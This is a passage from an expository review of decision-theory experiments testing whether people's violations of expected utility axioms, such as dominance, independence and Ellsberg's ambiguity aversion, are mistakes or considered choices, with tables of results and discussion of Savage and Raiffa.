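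Esponda and Vespa pointed out to people that their choice mattered only in some events, in both Ellsberg's problem and a voting problem, and found no clear reduction in violations. For a clear reduction, people had to imagine themselves in those events and choose. On their revision screen, Nielsen and Rehbeck explained the conflict but didn't ask subjects to do this, so some who left their independence violations in place might have changed their choices if asked. Herweg and colleagues' redesigned experiment avoids part of the difficulty by using only axioms that can be tested without mixtures.

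## Does the answer change when the reasons for a violation are visible?

Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people a rule and the choices that broke it, but nothing on the screen suggested why anyone might want to break the rule. Herweg and colleagues rebuilt the experiment around one possible reason, the wish to avoid regret. About 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional, the opposite of what Nielsen and Rehbeck had found. However, making the reason visible seems to have had little to do with the difference in results.

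### Regret as a reason

A person who takes one option may later learn that the other would have paid more. In one of the experiment's problems, a computer draws a number from 1 to 100, and the two options pay as follows:

| Option | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%. The first option therefore dominates the second. But if the number 85 comes up, the first option pays nothing and the second pays €30. Someone who chooses the second option can miss out on at most €21.

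How much this matters depends on how fast regret grows with the sum missed. If regret is proportional to that sum, the first option is still better, because it misses €7.62 on average and the second misses €7.98. But if regret grows with the square of the sum, the average square is about 195 for the first option and 122 for the second, so someone who wants to minimize regret chooses the second, even though it is dominated. In 1992, the economists Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported that 42% of 90 subjects chose the dominated option in a version with smaller prizes.

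Economists disagree about whether avoiding regret is rational. A defender can say that regret is unpleasant, so paying a little to avoid it is no stranger than paying for comfort. A critic can reply that drawing 85 doesn't make the first option a worse choice than it was before the draw, so the person should try to overcome the regret instead of paying to avoid it.

Regret can also explain violations of the other three axioms in the experiment. It can lead people to violate transitivity by making their preferences circular, because they think of different missed prizes when they compare different pairs of options. It can also lead them to violate consistency. Herweg and colleagues define this axiom more broadly than Nielsen and Rehbeck did, requiring a person to treat two lotteries alike if they offer the same prizes with the same chances, even if different numbers win. Savage relied on this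 assumption when he lined up Allais's prizes on tickets, and Hagen's rearranged table cast doubt on it.

For branch independence, one of the two tests was a small Allais problem:

| Option | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | €15 | €15 | €15 |
| First choice, riskier | €0 | €24 | €15 |
| Second choice, safer | €0 | €0 | €15 |
| Second choice, riskier | €0 | €24 | €0 |

The second choice replaces a 50% chance of €15 with a 50% chance of nothing in both options, so branch independence requires the same answer both times. Someone who takes the safer option could miss out on up to €9 in the first choice and up to €24 in the second, which is a reason to switch to the riskier option the second time. Allais's preference for certainty leads to the same switch.

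The €15 disappears from the first two columns of the safer option but from the last column of the riskier one. Savage's sure-thing principle concerns outcomes that two options share in the same event, so it doesn't link these two choices. Someone who compares the options' prizes within each event can therefore violate branch independence here without violating the sure-thing principle.

### The new design

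Herweg and colleagues ran the experiment at the University of Bonn in November 2022 with 349 subjects, mostly undergraduates, who earned about €26 each for 90 minutes. They kept the three stages of choosing axioms, choosing lotteries and revising, but changed much of what happened in each.

They dropped the control axioms, which might have made the real ones look better by comparison. They called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules, partly because they feared that German students would take "rule" to mean a regulation. Each assistant came with a verbal explanation and an example about ice cream. In the revision stage, subjects saw what they had chosen and what the assistant would have chosen, but they weren't told that their choices were inconsistent with a rule.

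Every subject went through a revision for all four axioms, including those who had never chosen an axiom and those who had never broken one. The choices that tested an axiom appeared together, so subjects could see whether they had broken it once, twice or not at all. Nielsen and Rehbeck had presented each conflict separately.

Two displays showed what each option paid for the same number. In one, 122 subjects saw a table like the first one above, and in the other, 115 saw a list with the winning numbers beside each prize. Another 112 subjects saw only the prizes and their probabilities, as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study.

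The instructions for these stages didn't mention regret. The displays let subjects notice what they might miss out on, but nobody argued that this was a good reason to break an axiom, whereas Humphrey and Kruse had made that argument using Allais's reasons. Subjects also decided which assistants they wanted before they saw any of the lotteries.

### How many violations were intentional?

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the axiom and had changed their choices to obey it. They counted it as intentional if the person ended up not wanting the axiom and was still breaking it. They left other combinations unclassified, such as wanting the axiom while still breaking it.

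These are the results for the 237 subjects who saw one of the two fuller displays. (The counts follow from the published percentages. The paper's text swaps the category numbers for mistakes and intentional violations in places, but its definitions and totals settle which is which.)

| Axiom | Chose it at the start | Broke it at least once | Mistakes | Intentional | Intentional share of the two |
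|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 52% | 41 | 34 | 45% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 11 | 30 | 73% |
| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 15 | 45 | 75% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 6 | 58 | 91% |

On average, 61% of subjects chose an axiom, compared with about 85% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory study. The new labels and the missing control axioms may explain some of the drop. For consistency, though, the two studies measured agreement with different rules, and it is easier to agree to repeat a choice than to agree that the arrangement of the winning numbers never matters. As in the earlier study, choosing an axiom didn't make people less likely to break it.

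Testing 237 people on four axioms gave 948 patterns of behaviour to classify. In 380 of them, the person's original choices broke the axiom. Of these violations, 44% were finally classed as intentional, 19% as mistakes and 37% as neither. The headline figure of 70% intentional leaves out the violations classed as neither.

The results by person need the same care. Herweg and colleagues report that 24% of subjects behaved like expected utility maximisers, 24% made only mistakes and 52% violated axioms intentionally. Those percentages cover only the people they could classify:

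| Group | People | Share of all 237 |
|---|---|---|
| Never broke an axiom | 26 | 11% |
| Broke at least one, always by mistake | 26 | 11% |
| Broke at least one, always intentionally | 55 | 23% |
| Unclassified | 130 | 55% |

So about a quarter of the subjects, not half, were consistent intentional violators. More than half of those 55 people had broken only one of the four axioms. The paper's abstract describes the group as people who "refute the normative value of these axioms", which is too broad for someone who broke only branch independence, for example.

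### People who never asked for the axiom

Much of the difference from Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from including people who hadn't chosen the axiom at the start. Without them, the intentional share of the clearly classified violations falls from 45% to 13% for dominance, from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 75% to 45% for consistency, similar to the fall for branch independence described earlier. Branch independence is then the only axiom that still has more intentional violations than mistakes, and that difference could be due to chance.

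Herweg and colleagues included these people because, as Humphrey and Kruse had argued, someone who declines an axiom, violates it and then leaves their choices unchanged appears to reject it. The instructions support this reading. Subjects were to pick an assistant only if it would make the best decision for them in every case, so someone who rejected an axiom because of a single exception was right to decline it.

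But someone who ignored the revision stage could have left the same record. In 143 of the 380 cases, the person had broken an axiom they hadn't chosen. If every subject had ignored the revision stage, all 143 violations would have been classified as intentional, because a violation counts as a mistake only if the person changes a choice.

Leaving the original decisions alone was also the easiest option. Subjects could not alter them while reading the information screens, and had to click a button marked "Make Changes" before they could alter anything. In 90% of cases, people ended with the same view of the axiom they started with.

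Herweg and colleagues considered whether fatigue could explain their result. They reply that 29% of the intentional violators had changed their mind about the axiom, compared with only 3% of those who made mistakes. This is good evidence that some people thought about the conflict, since they had first asked for an axiom and then gave it up. It doesn't help with the other 71%, who had never asked for it. (The separate percentages for each axiom imply that this group was even larger, at nearly 80%.)

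Some of those people may have wanted to choose for themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that people generally dislike having choices made for them. In Bonn, 17% of subjects declined even the dominance assistant, which would only have picked the option with the better chances of winning money.

This problem doesn't affect the 237 cases in which people broke an axiom they had chosen (the number of subjects was also 237, by coincidence). In 30% of these cases, people kept the axiom and changed their choices to obey it. In 15% to 21%, depending on which published figure one uses, they dropped the axiom and kept breaking it. About half fell into the unclassified combinations. These results are closer to what Nielsen and Rehbeck found for independence than to either study's headline result.

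Many of the people who declined an axiom may really reject it, but some of them did nothing, so the count is skewed whether the whole group is left out or included. The share of intentional violations among the clear cases probably lies between the two sets of figures, which is between 43% and 73% for transitivity.

### Did seeing the reason matter?

If people broke axioms to avoid regret, a display that lines up the missed prizes should produce more violations that they are willing to defend. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, a conference abstract of the same experiment, presents the effect of the display as a main question. The table and the list produced no systematic difference in either choices or revisions. The comparison with the 112 people who saw only prizes and probabilities is more revealing:

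| Axiom | Broke it, fuller displays | Broke it, plain display | Intentional share, fuller displays | Intentional share, plain display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 52% | 0% | 45% | – |
| Transitivity | 28% | 45% | 73% | 83% |
| Consistency | 40% | 27% | 75% | 71% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 47% | 91% | 87% |

The share choosing a dominated option fell from 52% with the fuller displays to zero when the prizes appeared in order of size, because the better chances were then obvious. This drop doesn't show that regret was responsible, since the fuller displays gave people a reason to choose the dominated option but also made it harder to see that it was dominated.

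For the other three axioms, the intentional share was about as high when the display gave no hint of what a person might miss out on. Violations of transitivity and branch independence even became more common. Regret might still have influenced some people, but the main result held even when they couldn't see its source. The comparison can't show whether the same is true of certainty, because a guaranteed €15 is easy to see in any display.

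The figure for consistency casts more doubt on the classification. In the plain display, the two problems that tested this axiom were identical, so a violation meant giving different answers to the same question, which avoiding regret can't explain. Yet 71% of the clearly classified violations counted as intentional. Some people may like to vary their answers when they have no strong preference, but it is more likely that many were nearly indifferent and saw no point in revising them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects, by contrast, had usually corrected their conflicts with consistency.

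### Different problems, different answers

In the June 2024 version of the paper, Herweg and colleagues used the same data but drew a stronger conclusion, that the results cast "severe doubt" on the appeal of the standard theory as a guide to choice. They argued that their findings did not depend on how they counted. In the 2026 version, they emphasise how much excluding some subjects matters and concede that they cannot say conclusively whether people accept the axioms.

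The 2024 argument rests on the plain-display group. Herweg and colleagues applied Nielsen and Rehbeck's method to it, counting only people who had chosen an axiom and then broken it:

| Study (same four axioms) | Conflicts | Left the conflict | Dropped the axiom | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn, plain display | 95 | 52% | 36% | 11% |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck | 309 | 38% | 14% | 44% |

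So even people who had asked for an axiom gave it up three times as often as they corrected their choices. Excluding the people who declined an axiom therefore can't explain the whole difference between the studies. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because someone in Bonn who broke an axiom twice and then dropped it counts as two conflicts.

Herweg and colleagues also applied their own categories to Nielsen and Rehbeck's data. They assumed that any violation of an axiom the person had declined was intentional, and still classified about two thirds of the clear violations as mistakes.

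The choice of problems probably explains much of the remaining difference between the studies. Nielsen and Rehbeck's dominance questions used a misleading layout that obscured the better option, and Herweg and colleagues compare them to optical illusions. People have little reason to defend such an error once they see it. The Bonn problems came from studies in which people had broken axioms in ways that regret theory predicts.

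In the earlier study, people corrected most of their conflicts with transitivity, which had mainly come from a list of prices. In Bonn, the conflicts came from circular choices among three lotteries with similar average payoffs, and in the plain display nobody corrected any of the 42 conflicts. People may therefore accept transitivity when a violation looks like a slip, but keep their choices when each one seemed reasonable by itself.

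## What happens when people think again without being taught an axiom?

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave subjects an argument about an axiom, or the axiom itself as a rule or "choice assistant". Other researchers present no axiom and instead ask the same questions again, let people see how their gambles turn out, or put two versions of a problem side by side and ask whether the answers should match. People's choices usually become more consistent with expected utility theory, but this may have little to do with accepting its axioms.

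They may simply make fewer random errors. Suppose a person's preferences obey the independence axiom, but in each choice she picks the wrong option by accident with probability e. She breaks the axiom when exactly one of two related choices goes wrong, which happens with probability

2e(1 − e).

If e falls from 20% to 10% as she gets used to the task, her violations fall from 32% to 18%, even if she never thinks about how the two choices are related. For someone who really prefers the Allais pattern, the same fall in e makes violations more common. She shows the pattern when she makes both choices without error, so its frequency rises from 64% to 81%.

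People may also learn from outcomes. If a gamble has an 80% chance of winning, someone who repeatedly sees it pay out may stop giving up so much for certainty. Her choices may then fit the axiom even though she has never compared them with each other.

When a person compares two problems and changes an answer because she decides that the difference between them shouldn't matter, she is making a judgement about what the axiom requires, at least in one case. Only this kind of change bears directly on whether she accepts the axiom. If she just makes fewer errors, her answers can show that her settled preferences fit the axiom, but not that she has any opinion about it.

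### Choosing again and again

Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) gave 52 subjects 15 common ratio problems, in which the second choice scales down the chances in the first. Half the subjects saw their chosen lotteries played out as they went along, and half got no feedback. The published dataset, *Data Van de Kuilen & Wakker (2006)*, lists every choice and gives these totals:

| Group | Violations in first five problems | Violations in last five problems |
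|---|---|---|
| With feedback (26 people) | 61 of 130 (47%) | 37 of 130 (28%) |
| Without feedback (26 people) | 82 of 130 (63%) | 87 of 130 (67%) |

People who repeated the problems without feedback did not improve, while those who received feedback violated the axiom substantially less often. However, the groups were small and already differed on the first problem, where 12 people in the feedback group and 18 in the other group violated the axiom.

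The individual records suggest that the feedback group became consistent as more of its members always took the riskier lottery or always took the safer one. Six of the 26 did this on all ten questions in the first five problems, and 12 did in the last five, nine choosing the riskier lottery and three the safer one. Anyone who follows either habit obeys independence in every common ratio problem, without having to notice how the two choices are related. People who had watched the riskier lotteries pay out may have settled on taking them every time, and the dataset doesn't show whether they did this or came to accept the axiom.

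Random error doesn't explain all the violations either. Two people in the group without feedback chose the safer lottery first and the riskier one second in all 15 problems. Another did the opposite in 14 of the 15. These three people clearly had a settled way of choosing, but nobody asked whether they would defend it.

Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015), in *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*, expected feedback to help in a similar way when people don't know the probabilities. They recruited 63 students in Johannesburg and used an urn with 20 red, 20 yellow and 60 blue balls, but told the students only that it held 100 balls. Each student answered 15 pairs of questions like this one (in rand, at about ten to the US dollar):

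| Option | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| First choice, riskier | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Second choice, riskier | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A red ball pays the same under both options in each choice, so the sure-thing principle requires a person to take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. After every question, 31 of the students saw a ball drawn from the urn. They learned a good deal from the draws, and at the end they estimated the share of blue balls at 54% on average, compared with 36% among the 32 students who saw no draws. Yet their violations did not clearly decline. Among the students who saw no draws, the share who violated the principle fell by about one percentage point per round, from seven people on the first pair of choices to three on the last.

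This is the reverse of what Van de Kuilen and Wakker found, and Nicholls and colleagues say they cannot explain it. With about 30 people in each group, the result may be partly due to chance. A draw between the two questions of a pair can also give someone a good reason to answer them differently, so some of the apparent violations may have been sensible reactions to new information.

The improvement among students who saw no draws is weak evidence for the sure-thing principle. Most of the change came from a rise, from 23 to 26, in the number who took the safer option both times. Someone who always chooses the safer option satisfies the principle without considering the red balls. Most violations in the experiment also followed the reverse of Allais's pattern, so the results provide little evidence about people who share his preference for certainty.

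In *The Impact of Learning by Thought on Violations of Independence and Coalescing*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2015) also gave people the same problems over several rounds. In later rounds, people less often violated independence and coalescing, the rule that listing one prize as two separate entries shouldn't affect a choice. Birnbaum and Schmidt take this as support for expected utility theory together with the "discovered preference hypothesis", the economist Charles Plott's idea that people have consistent preferences but discover them only through thought and experience. However, people also answered less inconsistently over the same rounds, so part of the improvement may just have been that they made fewer random errors.

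If violations were only errors or misunderstandings, they should become rare among people who understand the problem. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of detecting choices that a better-informed or more skilful decision-maker would change, in experiments with more than 4,000 subjects. When they checked whether people had understood the facts of each problem, they found no sign that misunderstanding caused the common ratio effect. But the same check missed many plainly bad choices in tasks without risk, so this result doesn't prove that the effect reflects considered preferences. The other two methods conflicted, since the one based on people's reports of low confidence flagged choices that *lacked* the effect as suspect, while the one based on a comparison with riskless tasks flagged choices that showed it. The resemblance between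 choices in the risky and riskless tasks largely disappeared once people realised that the riskless tasks involved no risk.

Another approach is to let people revise their answers without telling them what might be wrong. Breig and Feldman (2024) ran such an experiment in *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, summarise the results from a 2021 draft. Subjects made 25 risky choices, made them all again, and could then revise some of them. Some people may answer a repeated question differently on purpose, to spread their bets, but they have much less reason to do this when revising, because the experimenters no longer pay out on the old answer. After the revisions, an index of consistency with expected utility theory, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.676 to 0.761, closing about a quarter of the gap. It would probably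 have risen further if people had been free to revise everything. But a person could raise the index by correcting a slip in a single question, so the increase doesn't show that anyone noticed a relationship between questions.

### One retirement plan, seven presentations

Benjamin and colleagues designed their own experiment to make people notice such relationships. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement, with each prize stated as the amount they could spend every year from age 65. The choices were hypothetical, which let the experimenters ask about sums large enough to matter for a whole retirement. Students received a flat $40.25 per session.

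All the questions came from one decision tree. In one version, the investor chooses at age 35 between plan A, which guarantees $100,000 a year, and plan B, whose investments have an even chance of doing well or badly. Under plan B, the investor chooses again at age 50. If the investments have done well, the options are $150,000 for certain or an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. If they have done badly, the options are $72,000 for certain or an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

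The students saw parts of this tree in seven different presentations. The simplest showed a single choice at age 50, and the most condensed showed whole plans as lotteries:

| Presentation | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice after a bad result, by itself | $72,000 for certain | 50% $108,000; 50% $52,000 |
| Whole plans, as lotteries | 50% $150,000; 50% $72,000 | 50% $150,000; 25% $108,000; 25% $52,000 |

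The second row mixes each option in the first with a 50% chance of $150,000. Independence therefore requires the same answer in both rows. Few people would see this at a glance, so Benjamin and colleagues divided the move from one presentation to the other into six small steps. One step requires a person to make the same choice whether they already know how the investments did or are deciding in advance. The last treats a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same final chances. A student could judge each step without understanding the whole axiom.

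After a student had made 37 choices, a computer searched for neighbouring presentations in which the student had answered differently. It displayed both answers, and the student said whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices or whether the choices should be the same. Students who thought they should be the same then picked the answer they preferred, but could still change their minds and keep both. Students whose preferences ran in a circle could rank the options or tick a box to refuse. The computer went through this whole procedure twice. Two to four weeks later, 237 students returned and repeated everything, most with different sums of money.

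These 237 students changed their answers to agree in 46% of conflicts. The computer had also mixed in pairs of answers that already agreed, and students made those inconsistent only 1.9% of the time. This is how often their answers conflicted at each step, as a share of the conflicts possible:

| What differs between the two presentations | First answers | End of first session | Start of second session | End of second session |
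|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the rest of the tree is visible | 12.9% | 5.9% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| Whether the person already knows how the investments did | 12.3% | 9.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Whether the plan includes the earlier choice between A and B | 13.9% | 17.2% | 11.8% | 14.2% |
| Choosing step by step or between whole plans | 24.1% | 14.5% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| Whole plans or the lotteries they amount to | 22.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 8.1% |
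| Two-stage or one-stage lotteries | 26.1% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| All steps | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |

Circular preferences declined even more, from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. Some of the old conflicts returned between sessions, but students were still more consistent at the start of the second session than at the start of the first. This was true even of students who now faced different sums. Those students can't simply have remembered their answers, although they may have remembered that the experimenters would ask about inconsistencies.

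Students' explanations support the idea that many, but not all, of them had recognised an equivalence. Of those who changed an answer, 46% said they had made a mistake at first, and 38% said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. In 57% of their explanations for leaving a conflict in place, students said the situations really were different. These cases are the best candidates for intentional violations. In another 25%, students said some options were equally good.

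By the end, two thirds of the students still had at least one conflict, down from 96% at the start. Independence follows only if a person accepts every step, so many people can violate the full axiom even when few have a conflict at any one step.

### The step that didn't improve

Conflicts at one step were as common at the end as at the beginning, despite reflection. At this step, students' answers for age 50 sometimes depended on whether their plan included turning down the guaranteed income of plan A. (The paper's introduction lists a different step as the exception, but its results and discussion both list this one.) Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some people may have a considered preference for letting a forgone option influence a later choice. For example, someone who has given up a guaranteed $100,000 may judge every later prize against it.

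They tested a simple model of this idea, which predicts that people who have turned down the guaranteed income will take more risks afterwards. About as many students became more cautious as became bolder, so the model doesn't explain the conflicts. The lack of improvement might also come partly from how the steps fit together, rather than from a considered attachment to the forgone income. The presentation that includes the choice between A and B belongs to two steps, so a student who changes their answer to it to agree with the whole-plan comparisons may create a new conflict with the simpler presentation.

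### Did people become less cautious?

Students' revised answers were slightly riskier. In the choices at age 50, the share taking the riskier option rose by about 0.4 percentage points with each stage of the experiment. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the rise to smaller random errors rather than to lower risk aversion. When they fitted a model that separates a person's taste for risk from random error, they found no systematic change in average risk aversion, while the variance of the errors fell by about 70%.

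The two findings are compatible because the model's typical student is fairly willing to take risks, only a little more cautious than someone whose utility is the square root of money. Without errors, she would take the risky option in every version of the experiment, so she takes the safe option only by mistake. If her error rate falls from 30% to 20%, so does her share of safe choices, even though her taste for risk stays the same.

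However, the model assumes that people's true preferences obey expected utility theory and treats any departure from it as an error. The 70% figure therefore measures how much closer the students came to the theory, but it can't show that their departures were errors.

### Does showing an axiom invite agreement?

Benjamin and colleagues think their approach avoids a weakness in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, which asked people to select general rules. They write that when people see an axiom stated outright, "the logic and simplicity of the axiom can be seductive", while possible reasons for breaking it, such as regret, are not apparent. Nielsen and Rehbeck's control axioms don't supply such reasons. Experiments that present arguments for and against an axiom do, but one argument may put more pressure on subjects than the other.

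Benjamin and colleagues' own screens also put some pressure on students. Asking whether two answers "should be the same" comes close to stating a rule. Students also read that they had chosen one way in one question, "but" another way in a second. The researchers acknowledge that "but" hints at an error and recommend "and" instead. They also labelled matching options with the same letters in different presentations, which may have shown students which answers were supposed to agree.

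We can't tell how much this mattered from the pairs that already agreed. Students rarely changed those answers merely because a computer asked about them, but a student who saw two matching answers had nothing to fix. A tougher check would give the same label to options that really are different and see whether students made those answers match too. Benjamin and colleagues propose this for future experiments, and it would be worth doing because Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants so readily deferred to the opposite of the independence axiom.

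There is some evidence that the students did more than make their answers consistent. If they had made their answers match in an arbitrary direction, their final answers should have agreed across the two sessions no more than their first answers did. Agreement rose from 68.1% to 72.2%, and from 72.5% to 77.7% among students who faced the same sums both times. The increase is modest, and fewer random errors would also produce it. Benjamin and colleagues had also expected students to move, as Savage did, towards the answers they had given in the simpler presentations, but found no such tendency.

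## Does ambiguity aversion survive explanation?

Most of the experiments discussed so far stated the probabilities. Ellsberg's urn problems don't, and from the start he wanted to know whether people would keep their answers after thinking about the axioms. He reported in 1961 that few people changed their answers and that Savage kept his.

### Theorists who stood by their choices

Ellsberg put his problems to colleagues, many of them leading decision theorists, and asked them to reconsider any answers that broke the axioms. Gérard Debreu, Robert Schlaifer and Paul Samuelson obeyed the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey broke them cheerfully. Others were sorry to find the conflict but kept their choices. Howard Raiffa, a statistician at Harvard, was inclined to break the axioms, felt guilty about it and analysed the problem further.

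Ellsberg's survey was informal. He gave no counts, offered no money and had his own theory to defend. But his respondents understood the sure-thing principle as well as anyone, unlike the subjects of most later experiments. Those who knew that their choices conflicted with the principle and kept them anyway are very clear cases of intentional violation.

Ellsberg tested Savage in February 1958. In *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Zappia (2021) searched Savage's private letters for his reaction. In March 1962 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, a close ally, asked Savage whether he had seen Ellsberg's claim that Savage had answered inconsistently. Savage replied that he had read the article and talked with Ellsberg at length. He thought that Ellsberg was blind to certain aspects of the subject, but that there might be "a grain of truth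 in what he is trying to say". He didn't deny having made the choices, either in this letter or in anything else Zappia found.

Savage's silence is weak evidence, especially as few of the letters between him and Ellsberg survive, and Ellsberg is the only source for what Savage chose. Still, Savage announced in print that he had corrected an error in his response to Allais's problem, and he never said anything similar about Ellsberg's.

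Savage didn't give up the sure-thing principle either. In 1963 he wrote to William Fellner, a Yale economist who shared Ellsberg's doubts, that the assumptions in his book were "unsatisfactory to me in certain ways" but almost the best he could propose. He said that he made more realistic assumptions in practice but didn't know how to build a mathematical theory on them, and that he hoped to recognise a better system if one came along. In his book he had advised anyone whose violations survive deliberation to abandon or modify the principle, but he seems to have kept it because he had nothing to replace it with. A person can therefore endorse an axiom as part of the best available theory without finding it convincing in every case.

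### Written arguments

Fellner and Raiffa disagreed about whether hearing the arguments leads ordinary people to accept the axioms. Fellner told Savage that many very intelligent people in his experiments still felt differently about unknown odds after hearing both sides presented impartially. Raiffa reported that his subjects were at first inclined to violate the axioms but obeyed them once he suggested another way of looking at the problem.

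Camerer and Weber (1992), in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, describe how Slovic and Tversky gave 49 students Ellsberg's three-colour urn problem in their 1974 research. Before choosing, the students read one statement explaining the appeal of known odds and another explaining the sure-thing principle. Most found the first more compelling, and 80% then violated the principle.

In Slovic and Tversky's second Allais study, people also read the arguments before choosing, and most of them obeyed the axiom, even though they too tended to prefer the argument against it. The contrast with the urn study is the most direct evidence that ambiguity aversion survives explanation better than the Allais pattern does. However, both groups were small. Nobody in the urn study chose before reading the arguments, so we can't tell how many students changed their choice because of the argument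 for the axiom.

The psychologists Shawn Curley, Frank Yates and Richard Abrams repeated the result in 1986 with slightly different arguments. MacCrimmon had also given written arguments to business executives in his 1968 study, and they did not change their choices. But Camerer and Weber count 35 executives in this part of the study, and only 10% of them, three or four people, had shown Ellsberg's pattern to begin with. That is too few to show whether argument works. Camerer and Weber cite these three studies when they list "immunity to persuasion" among the established facts about ambiguity, a strong phrase for this evidence. They also point out that people may reject an argument because it is poor, while a more forceful version might pressure them to agree.

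People seem to care enough about known odds to pay for them. In a 1964 experiment by Selwyn Becker and Fred Brownson, about half the subjects were ambiguity averse, and these subjects were willing to give up an average of 72% of a bet's expected value to draw from an urn with exactly 50 red balls instead of one that might hold any number from 0 to 100. Someone nearly indifferent wouldn't pay that much. But MacCrimmon and Larsson found a limit to what people would give up. Of their 19 subjects, 15 showed Ellsberg's pattern when the known chance of red was one third, but only six still did when it was one quarter.

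Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve found a weaker effect in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*. They looked for the point at which people are indifferent between known and unknown odds, and ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary phenomenon.

The comparison with Allais's problem comes out differently when experimenters reword the question instead of arguing with participants. Esponda and Vespa's rewording reduced violations in Ellsberg's problem but not in Allais's. If the ball isn't yellow, both of Ellsberg's choices are between red and black, so a person who prefers red can choose it both times. Those answers are consistent, but they don't show that the person would accept the sure-thing principle as a reason to change inconsistent answers.

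### Raiffa's coin

In 1961 Raiffa used a coin to argue against Ellsberg's pattern. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Bet I is on red, bet II on black, bet III on red or yellow, and bet IV on black or yellow. Suppose a woman prefers I to II and IV to III.

Offer her two packages. In the first, she tosses a fair coin and takes bet I on heads or bet IV on tails, so she gets a bet she prefers either way. In the second, she takes bet II on heads or bet III on tails, which are the two bets she rejected. The packages pay as follows:

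| Ball drawn | Preferred bets: heads (I) | Preferred bets: tails (IV) | Rejected bets: heads (II) | Rejected bets: tails (III) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Yellow | $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |

If the ball is red, the first package wins on heads and the second on tails. If it is black, the first wins on tails and the second on heads. If it is yellow, both win on tails. Each package therefore gives her a 50% chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball, so she seems to have no reason to prefer one to the other.

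Yet she would rather have the first package if the coin lands heads, because she prefers I to II, and also if it lands tails, because she prefers IV to III. Like Savage's businessman before the election, she should therefore prefer the first package before the toss too, which contradicts her indifference between the two packages.

The argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require her to ignore the yellow balls. It assumes only that two packages are equally good if they give the same chance of winning whichever ball is drawn, and that she should prefer a package if she would prefer it however the coin landed.

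### Before the draw or after it

The usual reply is that a coin tossed before the draw need not have the same value as one tossed after it. If the ball is drawn first and kept hidden, the coin gives her an even chance of winning whatever the ball's colour. If the coin is tossed first, the second package offers a 50% chance only until the coin lands. If it lands heads, the package becomes bet II, a bet on black with an unknown chance of winning.

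Some arithmetic shows what she has to say. Let b be the number of black balls. Bet II wins with probability b/90 and bet III with probability (90 − b)/90, so before the toss the rejected package wins with probability

½ × b/90 + ½ × (90 − b)/90 = ½

for every possible b. The two unknowns cancel. Now suppose she is very cautious and judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. That is zero for bet II, if there are no black balls, and one third for bet III, if there are no yellow ones. The average of the two is only one sixth. But the urn can't lack both colours, so these worst cases can't both be true. Judged as a whole, the package is worth an even chance, and judged piece by piece it looks far worse. The preferred package comes to one half on either calculation.

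She can therefore be indifferent between the packages before the toss and still prefer bet I to bet II after heads. She is then rejecting Raiffa's step from what she would prefer after each result to what she should prefer beforehand. This position is coherent, but it creates a practical problem. Suppose she uses a coin to choose a colour in the unknown urn. Once the coin has landed, she holds an ordinary bet on one colour and may wish she could toss again. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) point out in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* that she could go on tossing forever, or give up and take the known urn. The coin therefore protects her only if she can commit to betting on the colour it selects.

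According to Zappia, Ellsberg argued in his doctoral thesis that Raiffa's reformulation suppressed significant information in the original problem. With the coin added, the woman faces an even chance in both packages, so the contrast between known and unknown odds that had driven her choices is gone.

### Both sides on video

Kuzmics and colleagues tested Raiffa's argument and a version of the reply on students in California. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls. Another held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. Each student made a single bet, on white, green or yellow, and won $10 if that colour was drawn. The probabilities a student assigns to green and yellow must add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. White has only a 49% chance, so expected utility theory rules out betting on it.

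Some students had a fourth option, in which a coin decided between green and yellow, while the others could only imagine a coin. A student chosen at random tossed the coin after drawing the balls, and the experimenters placed the bet accordingly. This option wins half the time whatever the box contains, so it beats a bet on white, which wins 49% of the time. It also removes the problem of commitment.

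One video went through Raiffa's argument ball by ball: if the ball is green the coin wins half the time, and likewise if it is yellow. The other went through the same bet by sides of the coin: heads leaves a bet on green and tails a bet on yellow, and neither has a known chance of winning. Neither video recommended a choice. This is how many students bet on white:

| What students saw | No coin option | Coin option |
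|---|---|---|
| No video | 26 of 58 (45%) | 20 of 54 (37%) |
| Raiffa's argument | 12 of 44 (27%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| The counterargument | – | 18 of 44 (41%) |
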